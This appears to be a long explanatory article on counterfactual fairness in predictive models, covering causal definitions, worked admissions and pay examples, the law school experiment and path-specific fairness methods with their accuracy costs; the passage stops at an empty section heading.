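# Counterfactual fairness in predictive models and what it costs in accuracy

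## What counterfactual fairness means and how it is calculated

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging whether a predictive model treats people fairly with respect to a characteristic such as race or sex. A model meets it if each person's prediction would be the same had that person belonged to a different group and had everything in their record that group membership influenced changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion for uses such as insurance pricing, lending, hiring and predictive policing, where the data may reflect earlier prejudice. Meeting the criterion usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. Much of the debate is about whether the gain in fairness justifies the loss of accuracy, and whether anyone can know what a person's record would have looked like in another group.

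In this literature, A is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which a decision should not depend. X stands for the features, meaning all other information about a person available to the model. Y is the outcome as recorded in the data, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, describes choosing which characteristics belong in A as a value judgement, which people have to make before any calculation starts.

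### Criteria that need no causal model

Several simpler criteria were already in use by 2017. One, fairness through unawareness, leaves the protected attribute out of the model's inputs, so that Ŷ = f(X). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered it ineffective because of "redundant encodings", features that predict the protected attribute. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a home address, the usual example, often predicts race with relatively high accuracy.

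Demographic parity is a condition on the predictions. It requires them to have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision and two groups means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

A bank satisfies demographic parity by approving the same share of applicants from both groups. Hardt and colleagues objected that the bank could do this by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other. They also objected that it rules out even a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever the groups default at different rates.

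Their own proposals take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity applies the comparison only to people with the favourable outcome, for instance those who would repay a loan:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equalized odds extends the requirement to people with the unfavourable outcome as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A perfect predictor always satisfies both, which is desirable only if Y is a sound measure. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are more likely to decide, unfairly, that members of a minority have violated parole. The recorded outcome then contains that bias, and a model can reproduce it while still satisfying equalized odds.

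Anyone who has a table of A, Y and Ŷ can check demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds without knowing what the features mean or how the attribute came to be associated with the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. They also proved that two situations can have different dependency structures, and call for different intuitive judgements about fairness, yet produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. Counterfactual fairness uses a causal model as further information to distinguish them.

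### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes. It consists of the observed variables, unobserved background factors (written U) that no observed variable influences, and one function for each observed variable. Each function computes a variable's value from its direct causes and any relevant background factors. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

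A small model with made-up numbers shows the whole calculation:

- A is 0 or 1, each with probability one half, like a fair coin;
- U has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and is independent of A;
- X = U + A;
- Y = X + U + noise, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else.

University admissions can serve as an example. A is which of two groups a student belongs to, and members of group 1 tend to get private coaching. U is the student's preparation regardless of group, X is an entrance test score and Y is a later grade. Coaching adds one point to the test score, which in turn affects the grade. Both X and Y are therefore descendants of A, while U is not.

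An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(A = 0) means setting A to 0. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an espresso machine to illustrate how intervening differs from observing. A low barometer reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure. In the admissions model, do(A = 0) removes the coaching from everybody. The equation for X becomes X = U, and the average test score falls from 0.5 to 0.

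### The three steps of a counterfactual

A counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom the analyst already has evidence. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish it from an intervention by how each treats the background factors. An intervention uses their distribution in the whole population, whereas a counterfactual updates that distribution using the person's record.

Suppose we want to know what a student with X = 1.5 and A = 1 would have scored in group 0. The standard method, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps.

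1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the record. Since X = U + A, the student's U is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value, A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute the descendants of A, keeping the background factors from step 1. The new score is X = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

The answer is 0.5 rather than the population average of 0 because this student was better prepared than most, and that preparation stays the same in the counterfactual. The calculation does not use the outcome Y, because Y has not yet occurred when the model makes its prediction and so cannot be evidence about U.

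Silva notes that an equation of the form X = U + A gives each person a single error term, U, which stays the same across all their counterfactuals. The equation therefore assumes that everyone in group 1 would have scored exactly one point less in group 0. Data on scores and groups cannot confirm this assumption.

In many models, the record only narrows down the background factors, so abduction (step 1) gives a probability distribution over U rather than a single value. The later steps carry that distribution forward, which makes the counterfactual score a distribution too.

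### The definition

Write Ŷ(a′, U) for the prediction that the model would give a person with background factors U if A were set to a′ and the features changed accordingly. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y, every record (x, a) and every other value a′ that the protected attribute can take.

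In words, a person's prediction has the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual cases. The expressions after the vertical bars are identical because both sides concern the same person, with the same evidence about U. The two sides differ only in the value A is set to. The features can change along with the attribute, as they do in the admissions model, so the right-hand side is not the prediction for somebody in group a′ whose features are also x.

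Because the formula compares probabilities, some researchers have disputed whether it concerns individuals or populations. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the original wording as ambiguous on this point and proves that the version Kusner and colleagues adopted is equivalent to requiring that no individual's prediction change. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the individual and distributional readings coincide if X and A together determine U, as they do in the admissions model.

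The readings can lead to different conclusions if the predictor adds randomness. Silva remarks that a predictor which flips a coin for each applicant is counterfactually fair, since the odds are the same whatever the applicant's group. But separate tosses for the actual and counterfactual applicant may land differently. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would require identical results, but decided against it, partly because it was unclear to them that an independent source of randomness would be unfair at all.

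Randomness can also enter through the features. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) use the example of students whose coursework depends on gender, ability and passing disturbances such as a distracting neighbour. Their counterfactual keeps the student's ability but draws a new disturbance at random. They assume that ability can be determined from the features and the protected attribute together, and prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to predictions having the same distribution in every group among people of the same ability. This is demographic parity applied separately at each level of ability.

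### Why non-descendants are safe to use

Kusner and colleagues draw a practical rule from the definition: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. (A itself does not count as a non-descendant here.)

The proof follows the three steps. Let W be any non-descendant of A. No chain of arrows leads from A to W, so A does not appear in the equation for W or in the equations for its direct or indirect causes. W therefore depends only on background factors and on equations that the action step leaves unchanged. For any given U = u, W takes the same value whether A is set to a or to a′, and so does any prediction g(W). Abduction infers one distribution for U from the person's actual record, and both sides of the definition use it. Averaging identical predictions over the same distribution gives identical results, as the definition requires.

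The background factors U are not descendants of the protected attribute A, so any function of U is counterfactually fair. Using only non-descendants of A is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. In the admissions model, the predictor 2(X − A) + 0.5 uses both A and its descendant X, but it is fair because X − A equals U. A fair predictor may have to use A in this way to remove A's influence from the features.

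### Three predictors and their total effect

The admissions model now allows a comparison between that predictor and two more ordinary ones.

The predictor from X and A with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value of Y given both. Since Y = X + U + noise and U = X − A, this is 2X − A. For the student with X = 1.5 and A = 1, the prediction is 2. In the counterfactual case, where X = 0.5 and A = 0, the prediction is 1. Switching the group changes the prediction, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

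An analyst who follows fairness through unawareness would fit a line to X alone. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 2.25 / 1.25 = 1.8, and the line is 1.8X − 0.4. The same student's prediction falls from 2.3 in the actual case to 0.5 in the counterfactual one, a change of 1.8, so leaving A out has made the unfairness worse.

| Predictor | Actual case (X = 1.5, A = 1) | Counterfactual case (X = 0.5, A = 0) | Change |
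|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor from X and A: 2X − A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Least-squares line from X alone: 1.8X − 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| A function of U: 2(X − A) + 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The reason is the term −A. Group 1 gains a point on the test, and a predictor that uses group membership as an input subtracts part of what that point adds to the prediction. Without that input, a predictor can't make this correction, so nearly the whole advantage remains in the prediction.

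In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive driving causes both accidents and a taste for red cars, while members of one race prefer red cars for unrelated reasons and drive no worse. If these relationships are linear, an insurer that regresses accidents on car colour alone gets a counterfactually unfair predictor. Adding race to the regression makes the predictor fair, because the coefficient on race exactly cancels the part of the colour preference that race explains.

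Whether unawareness increases or reduces unfairness depends on the causal structure. Suppose that in the admissions model, belonging to group 1 also raised the grade directly by two points, so that Y = X + U + 2A + noise. The best predictor from X and A becomes 2X + A, which changes by 3 when the group is switched. The line from X alone changes by only 2.2, its new slope, so leaving A out reduces the unfairness without removing it. Kusner and colleagues saw the same pattern in data on American law students, where the model that left out race and sex came closer to counterfactual fairness than the one that used them.

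The last column of the table concerns one student. Averaging the size of the change over everybody gives a measure for the predictor as a whole, which Zhou and colleagues call the total effect. For a protected attribute with two values it is

TE = E|Ŷ(1, U) − Ŷ(0, U)|,

where E denotes the average over the population. In the admissions model every student's prediction moves by the same amount, so the total effects of the three predictors are simply 1, 1.8 and 0. For a predictor that adds no randomness of its own, the total effect is zero if and only if the predictor is counterfactually fair.

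### What an average effect can hide

The vertical bars in that formula matter because they discard the sign of each change. The term "total effect" also has an older use without the bars. *PC-Fairness* (2019), for instance, defines the total causal effect as an average effect over the entire population, transmitted along all causal paths. In such an average, gains for some people offset losses for others.

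Loftus and colleagues construct an extreme case in which half the population has a background factor of 1 and gets a prediction equal to A, the person's group (0 or 1). The other half has a background factor of 0 and gets the opposite prediction, 1 − A. Half the people would receive a favourable prediction whether everyone were in group 1 or everyone were in group 0, so the average causal effect of the group is zero. Yet switching the group reverses every person's prediction, so the total effect, with the sign discarded, is 1, the largest value possible for a yes-or-no prediction.

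*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes separate measures for the two directions of change in decisions of this type. The positive switch rate is the share of unfavourable predictions that become favourable in the counterfactual case, and the negative switch rate is the share of favourable predictions that become unfavourable. In the example from Loftus and colleagues, both rates are 100 per cent.

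Average effects have the advantage that a randomised experiment can in principle measure them, whereas no experiment can show the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues accept the stronger assumptions that individual counterfactuals require because a model can satisfy a rule about averages while discriminating strongly in favour of half the population and against the other half. They argue that anyone who denies this is happening in a given case is already making a claim about counterfactuals.

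Comparing different people who have the same features can also mislead. Take two students who both scored 1.5, one from each group. The line from X alone predicts 2.3 for both, so it appears even-handed. The best predictor, 2X − A, gives 2 to the student from group 1 and 3 to the student from group 0, which looks like a penalty for belonging to group 1. The counterfactually fair predictor gives them 1.5 and 3.5, a wider gap. Ranking the three predictors by these gaps reverses their order by total effect. The comparison misleads because the two students are not counterfactual versions of each other. The student from group 0 reached 1.5 without coaching and has a U of 1.5, while the student from group 1 has a U of 0.5.

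## The case for removing every effect of a protected attribute

In the admissions model, the counterfactually fair predictor removes every effect of group membership on a student's score. Kusner and colleagues defend this policy on the ground that recorded outcomes reflect past injustice. One of their examples is a bank predicting who will default on a loan. Suppose that some employers are prejudiced and turn away qualified people from one group. Those people earn less and default more often, so the protected attribute influences default through employment. Although default is an objective event, even the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y is then not counterfactually fair, because some of the people who defaulted would have repaid had they belonged to the other group.

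Kusner and colleagues therefore try instead to predict the part of the outcome that the attribute did not cause. Among all functions of variables that A does not influence, they look for the one closest to Y under some measure of error. The bank would still use an applicant's qualifications, but not the effect of an employer's prejudice.

Loftus and Kusner, in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe a real case of a biased outcome in health care. An algorithm used across the United States underestimated the health needs of Black patients. It used past health-care costs to measure need, and Black patients' costs had been lower because racism had impeded their access to treatment.

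The moral premise is that people should not fare differently because of things outside their control. Loftus and colleagues connect it with luck egalitarianism, a family of theories that hold that inequalities due to luck are unjust. They also cite surveys in which most participants favoured redistribution, to a degree that depended on how much control people had over their situation. People do not choose their race, their birthplace or their inborn talent. But a fair predictor may still reward talent, which is among the background factors U, because the method applies the premise only to the characteristics that somebody has decided to put in A.

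### Red cars and high-crime neighbourhoods

Kusner and colleagues use two examples to show when a standard regression is already fair and when it is not. The first is the red-car insurer, whose predictor becomes fair once race is an input. With X for the preference for red cars, U for aggressive driving and Y for the accident rate, the simplest linear version is

X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

where α, β and γ are fixed, non-zero numbers. An insurer that predicts Y from X alone gets the slope

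λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. Switching a driver's race then changes the prediction by λα per unit of A. With both X and A as inputs, least squares gives

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

Substituting the equation for X reduces this to γU. The prediction then equals Y exactly, so the insurer loses no accuracy by making it fair. Leaving race out makes the predictor both less fair and less accurate.

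The other example concerns a city that wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood in order to allocate police. Its data give each resident's race A, neighbourhood X and whether the person has an arrest record, Y. Because of historically segregated housing, race influences where people live. Neighbourhoods with more police also produce more arrests, which adds an arrow from X to Y:

Y = γU + θX.

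The best predictor from X and A is now (γ + βθ)U + αθA. The last term is the effect of race on arrests through the neighbourhood, and including race in the regression does not cancel it. A fair predictor has to drop this term, so it predicts recorded arrests less accurately.

Equal opportunity would not help the city, because it treats the arrest record as the truth. Kusner and colleagues point out that Y = 0 means only that the police did not catch a person, who may still have broken the law. Their own remedy is also partial. It uses a function of U, which they define as the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that affect both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. That function still predicts arrests, so if the police watch poor people more closely whatever their race, that bias stays in the prediction.

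### The conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity

Predictive parity is the requirement that a given prediction be equally reliable in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0),

with the same condition for Ŷ = 0. The requirement became well known through COMPAS, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Loftus and colleagues recount how the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalized odds and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, which is predictive parity extended to every value of a score.

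Apart from special cases, no predictor can satisfy both sides when the groups have different rates of the outcome. Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 prisoners and 20 in another group of 100. A model flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. It catches 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group, as equal opportunity requires, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. But among the people it does not flag, 20 per cent reoffend in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, so predictive parity fails for Ŷ = 0.

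Kusner and colleagues answer that equalized odds and calibration both measure predictions against the wrong standard. They assume that race and Y have no common cause, so an association between them means that race influences Y. In that case, they argue, Y should not be the standard for a fair decision. If the target is instead the part of Y that race did not cause, which is independent of race by construction, the difference in rates that produces the conflict disappears. This answer will not satisfy someone who still wants to check predictions against recorded reoffending, because a counterfactually fair predictor can fail both criteria on that check. Loftus and colleagues add that if no causal path connects the protected attribute A and Y, a predictor built only from non-descendants of A satisfies both criteria.

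### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues propose a procedure called FairLearning for building such a predictor. The analyst must first supply a causal model of how the protected attribute and the background factors produce the features. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, infer the distribution of U from the person's features and protected attribute, and draw m samples from it. If the distribution has no simple formula, the analyst can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a general technique for sampling from complicated distributions.
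2. Replace each person's record with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values of U.
3. Fit a predictor, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, to the enlarged dataset. Its only inputs are U and any observed features that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and report the average prediction over its distribution.

The training target in step 3 is still the recorded, possibly biased outcome. The protection comes from the inputs, which contain nothing that A influenced. Steps 1 and 4 both use the protected attribute, so a lender or university has to know an applicant's race before it can remove the effects of race.

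How much information reaches the predictor depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

**Level 1** uses only observed features that are not descendants of the protected attribute A. The analyst only needs to know which features A influences. When A is race or sex, there may be few or no usable features.

**Level 2** adds latent variables, which are unobserved causes that the analyst assumes based on knowledge of the field. The observed features are noisy evidence of these causes.

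**Level 3** assumes that each feature is a function of its observed causes plus an error term, V = f(causes) + e. Subtracting the function's value from the observed feature leaves the error term, which the predictor uses as an input. In the admissions model, for example, X − A recovers U exactly.

Stronger assumptions let a predictor use more information, but data cannot fully confirm them. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts conjectures. Their analysis of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014 relies on a loose one. It explains searches, use of force and arrests by race and a single latent variable, which they label "criminality" and assume to be independent of race. Police arrested 12.1 per cent of the white men they stopped and 19.8 per cent of the Black Hispanic men, the highest rate of any group. The model estimates who would have been arrested had everyone been white,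 but Kusner and colleagues do not claim that it has a solid theoretical basis.

### The law school experiment

The main test in the 2017 paper uses data from a study by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the American law school entrance exam. LSAC began the study mainly in response to rumours that very few candidates of colour were passing the bar exam (LSAC, 1998). According to *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014), the study followed 27,478 students who entered law school in 1991. Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 students at 163 schools. The task is to predict a student's first-year average grade (FYA) from the entrance exam score (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA), race and sex.

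They judged that race and sex influence the LSAT, GPA and FYA, which leaves Level 1 with no usable features. For Level 2 they postulated a latent variable K, the student's knowledge, which affects all three measures. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

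The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and the lower-case letters and σ are numbers estimated from the data. K is independent of race and sex by assumption. A predictor that uses only the inferred K is called Fair K.

For Level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT scores, each from race and sex, and kept the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The Fair Add predictor estimates FYA from the two residuals. A student with a high residual did better than the average student of the same race and sex.

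Kusner and colleagues trained each predictor on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest. They report the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE | Change from Full | Change from Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | – | −2.3% |
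| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | +2.4% | – |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 | +6.4% | +3.9% |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | +5.2% | +2.7% |

The loss in accuracy should be measured against the model a school would otherwise use. It is 5 to 6 per cent if the school would otherwise use race and sex, and 3 to 4 per cent if it would leave them out. Fair Add is more accurate than Fair K because it makes stronger assumptions. It keeps a separate residual for each score, whereas Fair K compresses both scores into one quantity.

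*Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, an informal replication on GitHub, roughly reproduced these figures, with 0.873, 0.896, 0.936 and 0.918 in the same order. Only the result for Fair K differed noticeably. Inferring K took more than 45 hours of computing.

Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. It looks larger when the models are compared with a predictor that gives every student the same grade, which their paper does not do. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, made this comparison in a similar test with race as the only protected attribute. The constant predictor had an error of 0.952, the full model 0.896 and a latent-variable predictor of the Fair K type 0.932. The fair predictor therefore kept only about 36 per cent of the full model's improvement over the constant (0.020 of 0.056). *Towards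 counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) reports errors of 0.940, 0.883 and 0.904 for the same three kinds of predictor, so its fair predictor kept about 63 per cent. In that test the fair predictor also beat the unaware one, which had an error of 0.917. Grades and exam scores predict first-year results only weakly in these data, so small differences in samples and fitting can greatly change the apparent loss of accuracy.

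### Why the models looked nearly fair by sex

Kusner and colleagues also tested how unfair the two ordinary predictors were. They assumed the Level 2 model was correct and used it to generate artificial students, once with their original race and sex and once with one of these switched. The full model's distribution of predicted grades changed whenever they switched race between white and Black, Asian or Mexican. The unaware model showed a similar but weaker pattern.

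Switching a student's sex made almost no difference to either model's predictions because sex had little influence on the features in this dataset. The fitted weights of sex on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and on the LSAT they were 1.1 for both. The same two models could be plainly unfair by sex on a dataset where men's and women's scores differed more.

One could object that this kind of test assumes the causal model it should check. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the assumptions, to see how the methods perform with limited samples. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it gives a law school no evidence that the equations for K describe its applicants.

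### Does the method throw away useful information?

Some researchers object that removing every effect of the attribute removes too much. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), for instance, presents a method meant to "retain fair information contained in the problematic descendants". The objection is plainly right about Level 1, which would discard both the GPA and the LSAT in the law school data.

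It is weaker against the other levels. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on information. The analyst can still use features that the attribute influences as evidence about the background factors, and can build the most accurate predictor that the filtered information allows. Later work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, derives such predictors exactly. But the filter does remove the effect of the attribute itself, including any part that somebody might consider legitimate.

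That effect can also help predict a real risk. A business owner who faces prejudice from customers may well be more likely to default, and Silva asks whether ignoring that risk helps the applicant. He answers that a higher risk of failure is not a certainty. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction. He also wants institutions to share the burden of failure, for example through public or charitable funds for borrowers, or easier transfers for students who struggle on a demanding course. These proposals would protect applicants, but a fair predictor does not determine who should pay for them.

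Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) concede in *Causal Interventions for Fairness* that fair predictions address injustice only indirectly, in the hope that better decisions will weaken the link between race and outcomes over time. They propose acting on that link directly, and use data on New York City schools to work out how to allocate a limited budget for teaching resources.

### Must the causes of a protected attribute be protected too?

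A mother's race influences her child's race, but not the other way round, so the mother's race is a non-descendant of the child's race, A. It stays the same in a counterfactual that switches A, and a predictor that used it would therefore count as counterfactually fair. But a lender that penalised applicants for their mothers' race would still be discriminating.

Kusner and colleagues raised this case themselves. They attributed the problem to the choice of A, the set of protected attributes, and wrote that one should typically expect this set to include the attributes' own causes, a property called ancestral closure. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, read this as an explicit requirement. Silva replies that it was never a requirement and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph, which he had added after a discussion with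 reviewers. He says people have to decide case by case whether a cause of a protected attribute also deserves protection. The definition alone does not rule out discrimination based on a mother's race, so whoever chooses the protected attributes has to consider it.

Fawkes and colleagues had another reason for raising closure. If the set is closed and the background factors are independent of one another, the model treats group membership as though a randomised trial had assigned it. This implies that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would look just like the women who did apply. In reality, some of those men might never have taken the LSAT had they been born female. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Anyone who applies despite it is probably exceptional, but the researchers argue that such a model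 would treat that person as an average applicant without the disability.

Silva disputes that conclusion. If two applicants have the same score and only one has the disability, that applicant would have scored at least as high without it, and the other would have scored no higher with it. Any predictor that rises with both the actual and the counterfactual score must therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. By the same logic, the admissions model gives an uncoached student a higher prediction than a coached student with the same score.

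Silva's argument determines the direction of the adjustment but not its size. If only exceptional disabled students get as far as applying, the average scores of disabled and other applicants may be similar. A model fitted only to applicants would then underestimate how much disability lowers scores, and would give disabled applicants too little credit for overcoming it.

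## The case for removing only the effects judged unfair

A construction firm that selects workers by a strength test will usually hire more men than women. Because sex influences strength, a counterfactually fair predictor would remove that whole difference. Many people would accept the test for this job but object if the firm marked women down for being women or for having children. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use this example to argue that discrimination is only the part of a protected attribute's influence that follows certain causal paths, known as a path-specific effect. In their view, a fair model keeps the effects along unfair paths close to zero and leaves the others alone. Which paths are unfair depends on the decision, and they note that a fitness test would be inappropriate for hiring accountants.

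Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard real example. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. After adjustment for department, women did slightly better than men. If it is fair for sex to affect admission through the choice of department, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination.

### Resolving variables and proxies

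Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, sort the descendants of A by whether their influence on a decision is acceptable. A resolving variable, such as choice of department, is one that A influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy, such as a person's name, is a descendant of A that should not affect the decision.

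These labels support two opposite default assumptions. A sceptic treats every route from A to the prediction as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a benevolent analyst allows every route unless it passes through a proxy. The sceptic would therefore block a route that nobody has labelled, and the benevolent analyst would leave it open.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot, in general, show whether a predictor passes the sceptic's test, even when the resolving variables are known. Their proof uses the same two situations that Hardt and colleagues used to argue against oblivious criteria.

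They also show how to remove a proxy's influence. Suppose that a proxy P affects another feature X, so that

X = αA + βP + noise,

and the predictor is λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P to a value p contributes (λ₁ + λ₂β)p to the prediction, both directly and through X. This contribution vanishes if λ₁ = −λ₂β, which leaves the predictor λ₂(X − βP). The model therefore needs the proxy as an input in order to cancel its influence, just as the admissions model needed A. The analyst also has to know β, the causal effect of P on X. Regressing X on P alone gives the wrong number, because A influences both.

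The same procedure works for the sceptic if the model can use A. If the model can't use A, the analyst has to drop X, including any information that came through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test either procedure on data.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Labelling whole variables is a coarse way to separate fair influence from unfair influence. A finer way is to measure the effect along each route. Take a model of pay in which A is a person's group, W is a qualification and Y is the salary:

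- A is 0 or 1, like a fair coin;
- W = A + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance 1;
- Y = A + W + noise.

Members of group 1 are better qualified on average, and they also earn one unit more than equally qualified members of group 0. Write Y(a, W(a′)) for the salary a person would get if the employer treated them as a member of group a while their qualification was what it would have been in group a′. The average effects are then

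direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))],

indirect effect = E[Y(1, W(1))] − E[Y(1, W(0))].

In the pay model these are 1 − 0 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, which add up to the gap of 2 between the groups' average salaries.

On real data, part of a gap may not be an effect of A at all. If members of group 1 happen to be older and pay rises with age, their average pay is higher even though their group did not cause their age. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure this spurious effect for each group a as

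E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)],

the group's actual average minus the average if everybody were in that group. The gap between the groups equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, plus the spurious effect for group 1 minus the one for group 0. Counterfactual fairness leaves the spurious part in place, because age is not a descendant of A.

The direct effect closely matches one legal idea of discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked what the employer would have done "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had stayed the same.

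### Training a predictor with chosen effects near zero

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model by constrained maximum likelihood. They look for the parameters that make the training data most probable, on condition that the estimated unfair effect lies between two limits:

maximise L(data; parameters) subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated effect ≤ ε₂.

The fitted model describes what they call a "fair world". Among the worlds where the unfair effect stays within the limits, this is the one closest to the real world. They also allow limits that exclude zero, and suggest representing affirmative action by requiring a minimum effect along approved routes, such as academic merit.

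*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains why predicting for new people, such as job applicants, is harder. Their records come from the real world, so their features already carry the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's actual values for the affected features and average over the values those features would take in the fair world.

They tried the method on court records from Broward County, Florida, the data behind the COMPAS dispute. For illustration, they assumed that race may legitimately affect predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of being Black rather than white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Leaving race out of the model instead lowered it to 64.0 per cent.

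Accuracy fell much more on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records and is used to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent. Leaving sex out of the model kept accuracy at 82 per cent, but the researchers thought this did not remove the discrimination.

Chiappa and Gillam, who wrote *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that averaging over a person's features throws away information the model could fairly use. Their method corrects the features instead, with a restricted version of the usual three steps for a counterfactual:

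1. Infer the person's noise terms from the record.
2. Recompute the features with A set to a baseline value, but only in the links judged unfair.
3. Predict the outcome from the corrected features, again using the baseline value in any unfair direct link.

An employee in the pay model with A = 1 and W = 1.5 has a noise term of 0.5. The ordinary prediction is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If only the direct link is unfair, the prediction becomes 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. If the link from A to the qualification is also unfair, the corrected qualification is 0.5 and the prediction becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

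The assumptions needed depend on which links are unfair. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) shows that if only the direct link is unfair, the analyst can keep the person's features as they are and switch A in that link alone. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that to correct a feature, the model must also represent the unobserved noise explicitly, so that each person's noise carries over into the counterfactual.

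Errors in the equations can bring the unfairness back. If A's true effect on a feature is nonlinear but the model assumes it is linear, the inferred noise includes the difference and so still depends on A. Chiappa and Gillam counter this with a training penalty that pushes the inferred factors towards the same distribution in both groups.

They tested the method on three datasets:

- **Berkeley admissions.** They altered the records of 4,526 applicants to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used sex and department was 71.6 per cent accurate, and one that used only the legitimate route was 67.9 per cent accurate. Their method reached 67.1 per cent, so it lost little beyond the unfair information itself.
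- **Adult.** Accuracy fell from 82.7 to 79.4 per cent after 15,000 training steps. With 5,000 more steps it dropped to 74.0 per cent, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier.
- **German Credit.** Among 1,000 loan applicants, the fair and ordinary predictions were both 76.0 per cent accurate by the end of training.

Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model reached 72 per cent accuracy on Adult, less than a dummy classifier, so it had little predictive value there. The comparison supports Chiappa and Gillam's complaint about averaging. But Chiappa and Gillam's own result depends heavily on when training stops, and they do not explain the later collapse.

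### Fairness only where the attribute makes no difference

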